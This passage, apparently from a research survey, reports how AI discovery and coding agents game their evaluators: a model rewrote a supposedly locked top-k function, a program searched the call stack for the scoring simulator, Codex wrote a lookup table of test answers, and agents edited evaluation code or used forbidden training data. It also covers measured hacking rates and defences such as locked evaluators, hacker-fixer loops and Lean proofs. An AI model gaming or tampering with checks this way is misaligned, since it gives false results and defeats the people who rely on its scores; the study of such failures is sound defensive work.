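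The developers noticed the problem because the two programs scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the score of a model with nothing discarded. At the same level of compression, the best existing method they had tested scored 70.6, and their own best method scored 84.6. They recorded which entries the two programs kept and found that both had kept every one. This was exploitation, because the evaluator ran unaltered but did not enforce a rule that its designers had taken for granted.

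The exploit returned in a longer run, this time in code that the developers believed was locked. They had used marker comments, a convention that OpenEvolve shares with AlphaEvolve, to limit edits to the formula that scores each entry. The function that selects the top *k* was outside the markers. According to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the markers gave no protection because the instruction in OpenEvolve's default prompt was to improve "the program", with no mention of the markers, and the software that applied the model's edits did not reject those outside them.

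After 1,264 of the run's 1,500 rounds, a new best program scored 95.6 on the harder of the evaluator's two tests. The developers inspected it and found that the model had rewritten the supposedly locked function and dropped the same `[-k:]`. Earlier in the run, another edit outside the markers had cut a data structure from 22 fields to five.

The second exploit was tampering, because the locked function was the part of the harness that imposed the limit. It is a clearer case than the AI Scientist's edits to its time limit, because here the score certainly rose. Nobody had told the model that part of the file was off limits, however, so the exploit does not show disobedience.

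The exploit also led the search to drop a legitimate program in favour of others with higher scores. The program, found at round 1,073, scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the developers' own best method in the same setting. The developers went back to it and reported it as the outcome of the run. They could not say whether another run would find it again, because the other two runs they started had stalled.

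### A private scorer in CloudCast

A third case came from an experiment on how much a search depends on its first few candidates. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, used several tasks, including CloudCast, which asks for an algorithm that sends data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. A simulator works out the cost of the algorithm's plan in dollars, and the score is

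$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{cost}}.$$

The researchers read some of the generated programs and found one that searched the call stack instead of relying on the information it had been given. The call stack is Python's record of the functions that are still waiting for a result, and a program can inspect it. The evaluator had called the program, so the evaluator's functions were on the stack. The program looked for function names containing `sim`, `eval` or `runner`, which suggested a simulator or evaluator. It then tried to use whatever it found to score different plans privately and return the best one.

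The best genuine algorithms levelled off at a score of about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of $99. Programs that used the exploit typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than about $66.

This score was less misleading than the false ones in the KV cache case in one respect, because the simulator did evaluate the plan that the program returned. If the simulator is accurate, anyone who followed that plan would pay less. But the task was to find an algorithm that designs good plans from the information provided. In real use, there would be no simulator on the call stack, so the program could not choose a plan this way. That makes it gaming, and it counts as tampering because the candidate accessed the scoring code.

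This code is very unlikely to be an accident, because a data-transfer algorithm has no ordinary reason to search its callers for something named `eval`. A missing `[-k:]`, by contrast, could be a slip. The fragments look like guesses, which suggests that the model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote the search to find an evaluator whose code it had not seen.

Sakarvadia and colleagues dealt with the problem by discarding every CloudCast program that scored above 0.015. This filter is quick, but it would keep a program that used the exploit and scored 0.014, and it would discard a real breakthrough that cut the cost to $60. It also runs only after the search has finished, so it cannot prevent the search from spending effort on programs derived from an exploit.

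### Attacks that crashed the server

AlphaEvolve has also gamed an evaluator during safety research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They do this at a tiny fraction of the cost of having a second language model read every request. The team used AlphaEvolve to design better probes and, separately, to improve the prompt for an "attacker" model that disguises harmful requests to test the probes.

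The gaming occurred in the second project, where AlphaEvolve sometimes made the attacks so long that they crashed the servers running the target model. The metric counted a missing reply as a success.

The team found this in early runs and changed the metric so that a missing reply counted as a failure. It usually started with a small run, compared the optimised score with measures that AlphaEvolve was not optimising, and investigated any gap before launching a larger run. In the final results, an attack counted as a success only if it got past the monitor and drew a reply that a language model judged harmful. By that standard, AlphaEvolve raised the attacker's success rate from 20% to 26%.

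This is best described as exploitation, because a badly written rule rewarded silence. It comes close to tampering, though, because the candidate produced the silence by breaking something the evaluator needed. If an error like this had gone unnoticed, safety researchers would have had a test set full of "successful" attacks that no attacker could use, and might have adjusted their defences to stop them.

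In the search for better probes, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the error on the validation data dropped sharply early in the run. Kramár and colleagues attribute much of that drop to luck, because the same design performs better or worse depending on the random numbers used to start its training. The improvement was smaller on separate test data but still substantial, with a weighted error of 2.53% for the final design and 3.53% for the kind of probe that AlphaEvolve had started from. Training each design several times reduced the noise. This was not gaming, but as with gaming, a user who looked only at the optimised score would have overestimated the improvement.

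Late in that run, the best programs also began to include odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because a prompt had asked for crazy suggestions. This is another reason not to trust a program's comments to explain why it works.

### The cases that nobody reports

In the three 2026 cases, the researchers discovered the false gains themselves. In two of them, they had a particular reason to look: the KV cache programs would have beaten the method that the paper was presenting, and the CloudCast programs would have obscured the differences in a comparison of search methods. At Sakana AI, the false speedups were the headline result, and outsiders exposed them. People probably inspect a surprising result more carefully when it interferes with their study, though four cases are too few to prove this.

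The exploits were also crude. A 100-fold speedup is suspicious, as is a compressed cache that performs as well as a full one. A KV cache program that kept a quarter of the entries, rather than the 12% it was allowed, would probably have gained several points while still scoring well below the uncompressed cache, and might have passed for a modest discovery. The developers were also lucky to know what a perfect score looked like, because comparison with that score exposed the real exploit. On an open problem, there may be no known perfect score to compare against.

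Researchers who notice an exploit may not publish it, since a team that can fix its metric quickly has little reason to write about the problem. Kramár and colleagues describe one exploit in a few sentences and add that surprising failures like it were common, without listing the others. Companies that use these systems on private code may publish nothing. However, researchers have some incentive to report a clever exploit, because it makes a better story than an uneventful run. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to which kinds of gaming are most common.

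These reports also rarely include a total. The CloudCast account does not give the number of programs that searched the call stack, and the Sakana AI correction refers only to "a number of cases". Readers cannot calculate a rate without knowing how many candidates were checked.

A correction may also fail to reach people who use the original results. Sakana AI's kernels are still publicly available, and in March 2026 another team wanted to compare its own system with them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that, for each of 59 problems, the team took the fastest supposedly correct kernel from an archive of about 30,000 and reviewed its code. If the kernel appeared to game the benchmark, or merely called PyTorch, the team moved on to the next fastest. A less careful user could easily have taken the fastest kernel without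 checking it. The address of the original announcement now leads to Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a summary of the later paper that does not mention the February claims.

Two people can estimate how many exploits have been missed by reviewing the same programs separately. If one finds 20 exploits, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The method assumes that every exploit is equally easy to spot and that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Neither is likely, because both reviewers will tend to miss a subtle exploit, so the true number would probably be higher.

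Testing every program on tasks that the system never saw is more reliable than testing only the programs that look suspicious. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does this for thousands of runs on GPU kernels and other algorithms, which makes it possible to measure how often reward hacking occurs.

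## How often does gaming happen, and does it grow with longer search and stronger models?

Published rates of gaming in discovery systems range from zero to more than 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. Inspectors looking for outright exploits flagged 8% to 17% of programs written by strong models. Hidden tests give much higher rates, but those include programs that failed to generalise without gaming the evaluator. There is fair evidence that gaming increases as a search gets longer, but the evidence on stronger models is mixed.

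### A visible score and a hidden one

The largest measurement comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by the company Weco AI. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same team, reprints it in full. Each agent worked on a program for 100 steps. At every step it proposed edits, ran a visible test and used the score to choose which candidates to develop. The researchers held out a private test for evaluation.

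One set of tasks came from KernelBench, the benchmark of GPU programs, or kernels, on which Sakana AI's system had recorded its false speedups. For 43 tasks, the visible score was the kernel's speedup when run on its own. The private test used the kernel in training a whole model and measured the training speed. A run counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster than the original in isolation but did not speed up training, or if the private test failed altogether.

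The other ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems such as scheduling and packing. For these tasks, the visible score covered a limited set of test cases, and the private score covered the full hidden set.

The team tested three models in five versions of the agent, with three trials per task, for a total of 1,935 runs on KernelBench and 450 on ALE-Bench. In 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, the visible score rose without any real improvement.

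### Overfitting, bad luck and exploits

Most of the 46.8% on ALE-Bench is probably overfitting rather than gaming. The researchers write that hacking there "corresponds to overfitting the public instance set", and a program tuned too closely to a few cases still earned a correct score on those cases. The figures also do not mean that models cheated in three quarters of the KernelBench runs.

The KernelBench figure is harder to interpret. Exploits probably account for some of it, but a legitimate kernel can fail the private test too. The study's examples of exploits include edits that disable the gradients needed for training, work only for a narrow range of input sizes, or change the numerical precision of the whole program. As an example of a legitimate failure, suppose a kernel doubles the speed of a step that takes up 2% of training time. Training then gets only about 1% faster, and if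 the timing has a typical error of 2%, the test will show no gain about 31% of the time. The visible test had a similar weakness, because it counted any measured speedup above 1.0 as a gain. In later work, the team raised that threshold to 1.02.

SpecBench gives a better idea of the mix of deliberate exploits and other failures. It consists of 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or a C compiler. The visible tests check one feature at a time and the hidden tests combine the same features, so a program that meets the specification should pass both. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap. When they sorted the finished programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and it was far more common for features to work separately but fail together. One database passed every visible test but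 only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from another table.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores can appear even without optimisation against the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for a different test suite, under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. It had never been scored on SpecBench before, so gaming SpecBench's tests cannot explain the gap.

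Hidden tests therefore tend to overstate gaming, but they can also miss exploits in the harness, which may work equally well on both tests.

### Asking the agent to check itself

Four of the five agent versions in the Weco AI study used a form of self-critique called retrospection. The agent periodically reviewed its search history, including code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it thought so, later prompts included that warning, but the scoring did not change. The table gives the hacking rate for each version, averaged over the three models.

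| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

An effect that appears at 15% but not at 10% or 20% looks more like chance than a real optimum. Reviewing each new best score is a more sensible design, because that is when an exploit first succeeds. Under this design, the gaming rate fell by 19 points on KernelBench but rose by 21 points on ALE-Bench.

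Overfitting may be hard for an agent to recognise because it involves no obvious trick. This could explain why self-critique didn't help on ALE-Bench, but not why the rate rose. Some of the rise may be chance, since the ALE-Bench rates come from only ten problems and are imprecise. Gemini 3 Pro's rate without self-critique was 43.3%, give or take 19 points.

### Longer searches

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a real one. A task with a real gain but no visible one would reduce this difference, which may be why the figure at 100 steps is lower than the overall rate of 73.8%.

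On either reading, later steps added visible gains much faster than real ones. The researchers think the early steps captured most of the real improvements, and a longer search also has more chances to find and keep a false high score. They report this trend only for KernelBench.

The results on SpecBench are less uniform. The typical gap grew late in the search under two of the three search methods but stayed flatter under the third, which repeatedly refines one program and keeps the best version so far. The worst gaps persisted throughout and often grew.

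In one run, the coding agent Codex, working inside a tree search called AIDE, wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex later used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for every visible test, and wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that returned the stored answer for each test program. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it over the real compiler. This was loophole exploitation, because Codex was allowed to see the visible tests and did not tamper with the evaluator.

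Larger tasks also had larger gaps. Among the worst runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. This is weaker evidence of gaming, because large programs are harder to get right.

Memory may add to the effect of a long search. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that played a series of text games often needed several games to find an exploit, but then almost always reused it. Many discovery systems put earlier candidates in the prompt, so their models could learn an exploit from them and reuse it in a similar way.

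### Packing 26 circles

Ishibashi and colleagues looked for exploits directly. Their system, Vesper, uses a coding agent to write each candidate. The agent can read files, run tests and fix its own errors before submitting. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. The best legitimate packings score about 2.636.

After a candidate is scored, a second agent checks its code for exploits. Vesper doesn't let a candidate become a parent if this agent judges it to be an exploit. The checking agent always runs on GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a cheap model. Some runs also let the agent that writes the code search a database of earlier attempts.

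| Model writing the candidates | Database | Candidates per run, detection on | Share flagged | Best raw score, detection off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | above 10^10 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | above 10^10 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.636 |

No real packing can score anywhere near ten billion. The circles do not overlap, so their total area is at most 1, and a standard inequality then limits the sum of the radii $r_i$:

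$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \;\le\; \sqrt{26 \sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88.$$

For the runs without detection, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, which no real packing can reach, before picking the best one. After this filter, the stronger model's best scores without detection were at least as high, to five decimal places, as its best scores with detection, although they conclude that detection helped it. Detection would be more useful against an exploit that scored 2.7, which the filter would miss.

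The evidence is limited to one task, two models and two runs per setting, so the doubling from 7.8% to 16.6% could be chance. The paper reports no human check of the inspector's decisions. The inspector was the same model as the weaker writer, so it might have missed tricks that it would use itself. The last column partly eases this concern, because the weaker model's raw scores stayed within the honest range even without inspection.

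The weaker model also wrote far fewer candidates, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, because at a rate of 7.8% its two runs without the database would have produced about 16 exploits.

The stronger model may have gamed the evaluator more because it had little room left to improve its score honestly. It matched AlphaEvolve's score of 2.635 after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of its budget, and from then on only an exploit could raise the score by much. The weaker model also reached 2.636 in some runs without exploiting anything, which counts against this explanation unless it got there near the end. The timing of the flagged candidates would help settle this. If most came after the honest score had levelled off, the same model might game much less on a problem with more room for improvement.

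### Do stronger models game more?

Vesper's result suggests that they do, but other results from 2026 do not show a consistent trend. The Weco AI study gives these rates for its three models without self-critique:

| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

The order reverses between the two benchmarks. The ALE-Bench rates are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion from this, but the numbers show no clear sign of a general tendency to game.

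On SpecBench, models that scored lower on a general-knowledge test had larger gaps between their visible and hidden test results. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Claude Code running Opus 4.6, a strong model, still had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

SpecBench and Vesper may both be right, because they measure different things. Models often fail hidden tests because they program poorly, so a measure that counts these failures will tend to fall as models improve. The number of deliberate exploits could rise at the same time, because finding and writing an exploit also takes skill.

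Capable models working as research agents also differ widely in how often they are flagged for gaming. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), agents had ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do well on a given benchmark, and were not allowed to train it on the test data. A language-model judge flagged contaminated training data 23 times across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none, although it was capable enough to raise its models' score on a function-calling test from 1.5% before training to 62.8%.

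The trend that Vesper suggests may not continue with the newest models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that violations on benchmarks for general agents generally increased with each release, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

A better harness can reduce the rate of gaming even when the model stays the same. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that rewrote its own search code over eight days and kept the changes that did best on hidden tests. They then gave several versions of the agent, all running Gemini 3 Flash, a set of kernel tasks not used in the selection. The original version hacked in 55% of cases, one from midway through the run in 39%, and the final one in 32%. A version developed by human engineers also hacked in 39%.

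The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of only nine cases out of 38. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes were responsible. One possible cause is that every code-writing prompt in the final version includes a new reminder that a hidden test will decide the score.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. Work on GPU kernels shows why. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA project in which several agents at a time tried to speed up 235 GPU operations. Each new group could build on the valid solutions of the last. Automatic checks and a language-model judge looked for forbidden tricks. Some kernels did their work where the timer could not measure it, some saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs, and some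 replaced the timing function.

| Source | What counted as hacking | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Faster alone, but no faster or broken in training | One run of 100 steps | 73.8% |
| Srikanth and colleagues | More than 2% faster alone, but less than half the speedup left in training, or a crash | One kernel in one type of model, after 20 steps | 32–55% |
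| Lin and colleagues | Use of a forbidden trick | One submission | 14.5% |

A kernel that is really faster but doesn't improve training would count as hacking in the top row and as a success in the bottom row. Of the three rates, the NVIDIA rate is the closest to a measure of deliberate gaming.

The unit of counting can affect the measured rate even more than the definition of gaming does. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes 169 runs by research agents, collected for a benchmark that tests whether monitors can spot hacks. The median run had 264 commands, one of which was a hack. The median rate per command was 0.6%, but at least half of the runs contained a hack.

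Small changes in the definition can also change the measured rate a lot. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found hacking rates from 16.3% to 82.5%, depending on the task. In the task with the lowest rate, agents frequently read the test answers and used them to compare candidate models. The judge's instructions counted this as hacking only if the submitted solution itself used the answers. Using the answers to choose between candidates is evaluator tampering, and a definition that included it would have given a much higher rate.

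Access to the codebase matters as well. In their Vesper experiments, Ishibashi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenEvolve, which gets code from the model in a single call and gives it no access to the codebase. The model wrote about 1,500 candidates per run, and its best raw score was an unremarkable 2.54. In Vesper, the same model worked in a folder that contained the evaluation code, and it reached scores above ten billion with at most half as many candidates. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the model's strength cannot explain the gap in scores.

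Some opportunities to game arise by accident. In *PostTrainBench*, one public dataset had a section labelled "train" that contained the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice, and the benchmark's developers counted this as reward hacking.

Instructions can reduce gaming but don't reliably prevent it. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the hacking rate by about six percentage points, from more than 50%. In early versions of *PostTrainBench*, which had simpler prompts, the Codex agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its scores. The developers changed the prompts and added a judge to detect such behaviour, but they still found contamination when they tested more agents.

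In a long run, a model can also break a rule that it acknowledged earlier. About two and a half hours into one *PostTrainBench* run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it did so. By then, the rule was probably no longer in the model's context window.

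## Can the evaluator be repaired?

Instructions help only as long as the model follows them. Other defences change the evaluator or its surroundings so that breaking the rules brings no advantage. They protect the scoring rule, the code that applies it, the data it uses, or the interpretation of the results. Protecting only one of these is rarely enough, because a candidate can exploit a flawed rule or rewrite the code that applies it.

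### Overriding the settings that matter

Many repairs to the scoring rule either suit only one problem, like the exact arithmetic and conservative scores that Georgiev and colleagues adopted, or cover only known weaknesses, like AlphaEvolve's critique agent. A more general method lets the model change anything, then restores the important parts when the program runs.

Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, used this method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A program must reach a validation loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.28 on a machine with eight GPUs. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three. A modified version of OpenEvolve could rewrite any part of the leading program. At run time, the environment replaced the program's training data, validation data and validation sequence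 length with the official ones. It also inserted its own loss function and protected the masks that stop the model from looking ahead in the text. Looking ahead is the kind of leak that made some of the AI Scientist's language models appear better than they were.

The best of about 900 programs finished in 172.68 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the record at the time. Jin and colleagues give a single time for each program, so part of the gain could be normal variation between runs. The main change, storing some large matrices at lower precision, is a plausible way to save time. The override kept out trivial loss functions that are easy to satisfy, but it also ruled out any real improvement to the loss function, a drawback Jin and colleagues accepted.

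The override protected the measurements but not the way the search combined them. The database ranked programs by

$$s = t_{\text{step}} \times \ell_{\text{val}},$$

the average time per training step multiplied by the final loss, with lower values better. A model that has learned nothing has a loss of about 10.8 with the speedrun's vocabulary, 3.3 times the target. A program that skipped most of the work and ran each step four times as fast would therefore beat an honest one, unless the database first removed programs that missed the target. The reported record did have to meet the target, so the worst this flaw could have done was steer the search towards useless parents.

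### Locking the code and the data

Atinafu and Cohen (2026) compared editable and locked workspaces in *RewardHackingAgents*. Their agents worked on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each workspace held the training code, the test data and the script that computed the score. The evaluator lock computed the official score with a clean copy of that script kept outside the workspace, so agents could still edit the script in their workspace, but their edits did not affect the official score. A separate defence blocked any attempt to read the test data during training.

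Scripted attacks tried both routes in every run. Ordinary agents had only a prompt to improve the score.

| Workspace | Scripted tampering succeeded | Scripted leakage succeeded | Ordinary agents tampered successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully editable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both defences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary agents never tried to read the test data, so their leakage rate was 0% everywhere. Locking the evaluator made their median run 25–31% longer, partly because of the extra trusted scoring. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, using both defences added about 2% to the run time. Even a 31% increase is modest for a discovery system, because one exploit can waste most of a run.

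The 50% figure is a poor guide to how often agents tamper. Two agent designs each supplied half of the runs, and the rate was 50% with both language models, as it would be if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. Any edit to the scoring script also counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The models were small and old, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and may have edited files rather indiscriminately. The result for the lock is more dependable, because the lock held against scripted attacks that tried to tamper every time.

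Write-protecting the scoring script would not have stopped the AlphaEvolve candidate that gave its list a false length or the CloudCast program that searched the call stack for a simulator, because neither edited the evaluator. It is safer to run the candidate in a separate process and accept only plain numbers from it. The evaluator would then count the list's entries itself, and it would not be on the candidate's call stack.

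Blocking access to the test data also has limits. Atinafu and Cohen note that their file log, which runs inside the same process as the training code, can miss files read by another process. Once scores on hidden data guide the search, that data is no longer a held-out test, so the final evaluation needs fresh cases.

### Reading the results afterwards

The last defence is to check finished results, as Vesper's inspecting agent does and as self-critique tries to do. A simple check is to recompute the score with trusted code and compare it with the reported one, but a mismatch does not prove tampering. In Atinafu and Cohen's fully editable control runs, where the agent changed nothing, the two scores differed in 11 of 240 cases. If one run in a hundred involved tampering, mismatches from untampered runs would outnumber those from tampered runs by more than four to one. Atinafu and Cohen therefore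 count a mismatch as tampering only when the evaluator's code has also changed.

An agent told to cheat may still solve the task honestly. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 computer tasks by finding shortcuts. A language-model judge classed a quarter of the 4,848 successful attempts as honest solutions. The rest exposed exploitable evaluators in 323 tasks (16%). The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false positives.

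### Agents that attack and repair

Repairing 323 evaluators by hand would be slow, so Zhong and colleagues automated the work with three agents. Each round has three steps:

1. A "hacker" tries up to three times to earn full marks without doing the task. Later tries include a summary of the earlier failures.
2. If it succeeds, a "fixer" edits a copy of the evaluator to reject the exploit.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the harness discards the repair and shows the fixer what went wrong.

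The loop stops when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds of attack and repair. The hacker can read the evaluator's code in most rounds. Fixers working on different tasks can share their repairs.

Gemini 3 Flash, a small model, was used as both the hacker and the fixer. The researchers then tested the repaired evaluators with stronger models that could not see the evaluators' code. They used KernelBench and Terminal Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks for agents.

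| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: own attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: own attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest attempts accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench: known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: own attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
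| Terminal Bench: honest attempts accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench evaluator needed one more repair after the loop ended, because it rejected every honest solution as well as every attack. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution that never used PyTorch's standard tool for compiling custom kernels. The loop therefore had no test that would reveal that the fixers had blocked this tool along with the exploits. One cause was a ban on inspecting the call stack, which would have stopped the CloudCast program but also blocked the compiling tool, since that tool inspects the stack too. When the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that failed, it relaxed two of the checks. The attacks still failed, so the 0% is not just the result of rejecting everything.

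The 0% is still narrower than it looks. An attack counted as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12 times. A kernel with a false speedup of three times would count as a failed attack, although that is twice the average that Lange and colleagues reported after removing flawed tasks. Each model made only 49 attacks of its own, and 49 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. The attackers also got no scores back, whereas a discovery system gets a score for every candidate and may submit thousands.

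KernelBench was much easier to repair than Terminal Bench because the 100 KernelBench tasks in the study all share one evaluator. By the end, the evaluator for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks. Terminal Bench tasks have less in common, and some tests of the result also reject valid answers. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer compared the agent's calculations with a reference version, so an honest solution that changed the formula failed. Another task asks the agent to overwrite a file securely before deleting it. A secure deletion and an ordinary one look identical inside the container where the test runs, so the test cannot be repaired to distinguish them.

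The runs and tests together cost about $5,000 in model fees, which is cheap for an evaluator that many people will use but expensive for a mathematician who plans to run a search once.

### Formal proof

Formal proof repairs the evaluator as far as possible. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and a few standard axioms. The kernel either accepts or rejects a proof, so a discovery system has no rounding error or tolerance to exploit, and persuasive comments have no effect.

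A discovery system can use Lean as its evaluator. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which an evolutionary algorithm coordinates agents that write Lean proofs. The system solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Epoch AI, which runs a benchmark of open Erdős problems, also requires Lean proofs. It considers ordinary code that checks constructions "far from reliable", because it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones.

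The software around the kernel can still have bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in older versions of Lean that let a command report success although the kernel had not checked a finished proof. At least three proofs from the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed this way. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. They also maintain Comparator, a separate tool that checks a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the statement and allows only approved axioms.

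### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind library of 7,559 statements in Lean, gives an example. A contributor trying to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd required the coefficient of every power of the variable to be odd. But a polynomial's coefficients are zero for all powers above its highest, and zero is even, so no polynomial fitted the definition. Lean would have accepted a proof of any claim about all such polynomials, because there were none. The correction limits the condition to powers up to the polynomial's highest.

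The best-known case is Erdős Problem 124, a question about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. In November 2025 Harmonic's system Aristotle proved the library's version in Lean by itself. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, wrote in Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős had asked two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Bloom added that the proof did not appear to help with the harder one, from the original paper. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result.

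Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization, meaning a formal statement that does not match the intended one. The mismatch probably came from Erdős's own wording rather than from the people who wrote the Lean version, since Bloom confirmed that their version matched a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. The checker accepted a correct proof, and experts had to work out which question the proof answered.

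Such errors are fairly common. Contributors to the library have fixed 291 of them, and an audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match their sources. Only three of the 14 made the problem easier, while four made it impossible to prove. But the easier statements will be overrepresented among those a system proves. Suppose that 3% of statements are accidentally easy, and that a system proves all of those and 2.5% of the rest (roughly AlphaProof Nexus's success rate on Erdős problems). Out of 1,000 problems, it would report 54 solutions, and 30 of them would solve the wrong problem.

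Actual results can be much better than this. AlphaProof Nexus also settled 44 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that people reviewed all 44 and found no misstatements. A language model had first picked out conjectures that looked non-trivial, which may have removed some of the accidentally easy ones.

The library's maintainers use automated provers to find faulty statements. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the library, and people who inspect its successes mostly find misformalizations. They correct the statement and the provers try again, much as in Zhong and colleagues' loop. This can lead to a real result. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that when a user announced an Aristotle proof on 4 January 2026, the problem's vague wording left its intended meaning unclear. Two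 days later, Aristotle produced a formal proof of a clarified version, and nobody has found an earlier solution.

A formal statement is more trustworthy if experts checked it before anyone had a proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, the library already contained a formal statement of the conjecture, and a Lean proof used that statement to confirm the counterexample. OpenAI's Lean proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time also uses the library's statement of the problem, with only technical changes.

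Even then, Lean checks only the theorem, not any explanation in ordinary language that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, when the correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model wrote a correct one instead, so Lean's acceptance did not show that the original argument was valid.

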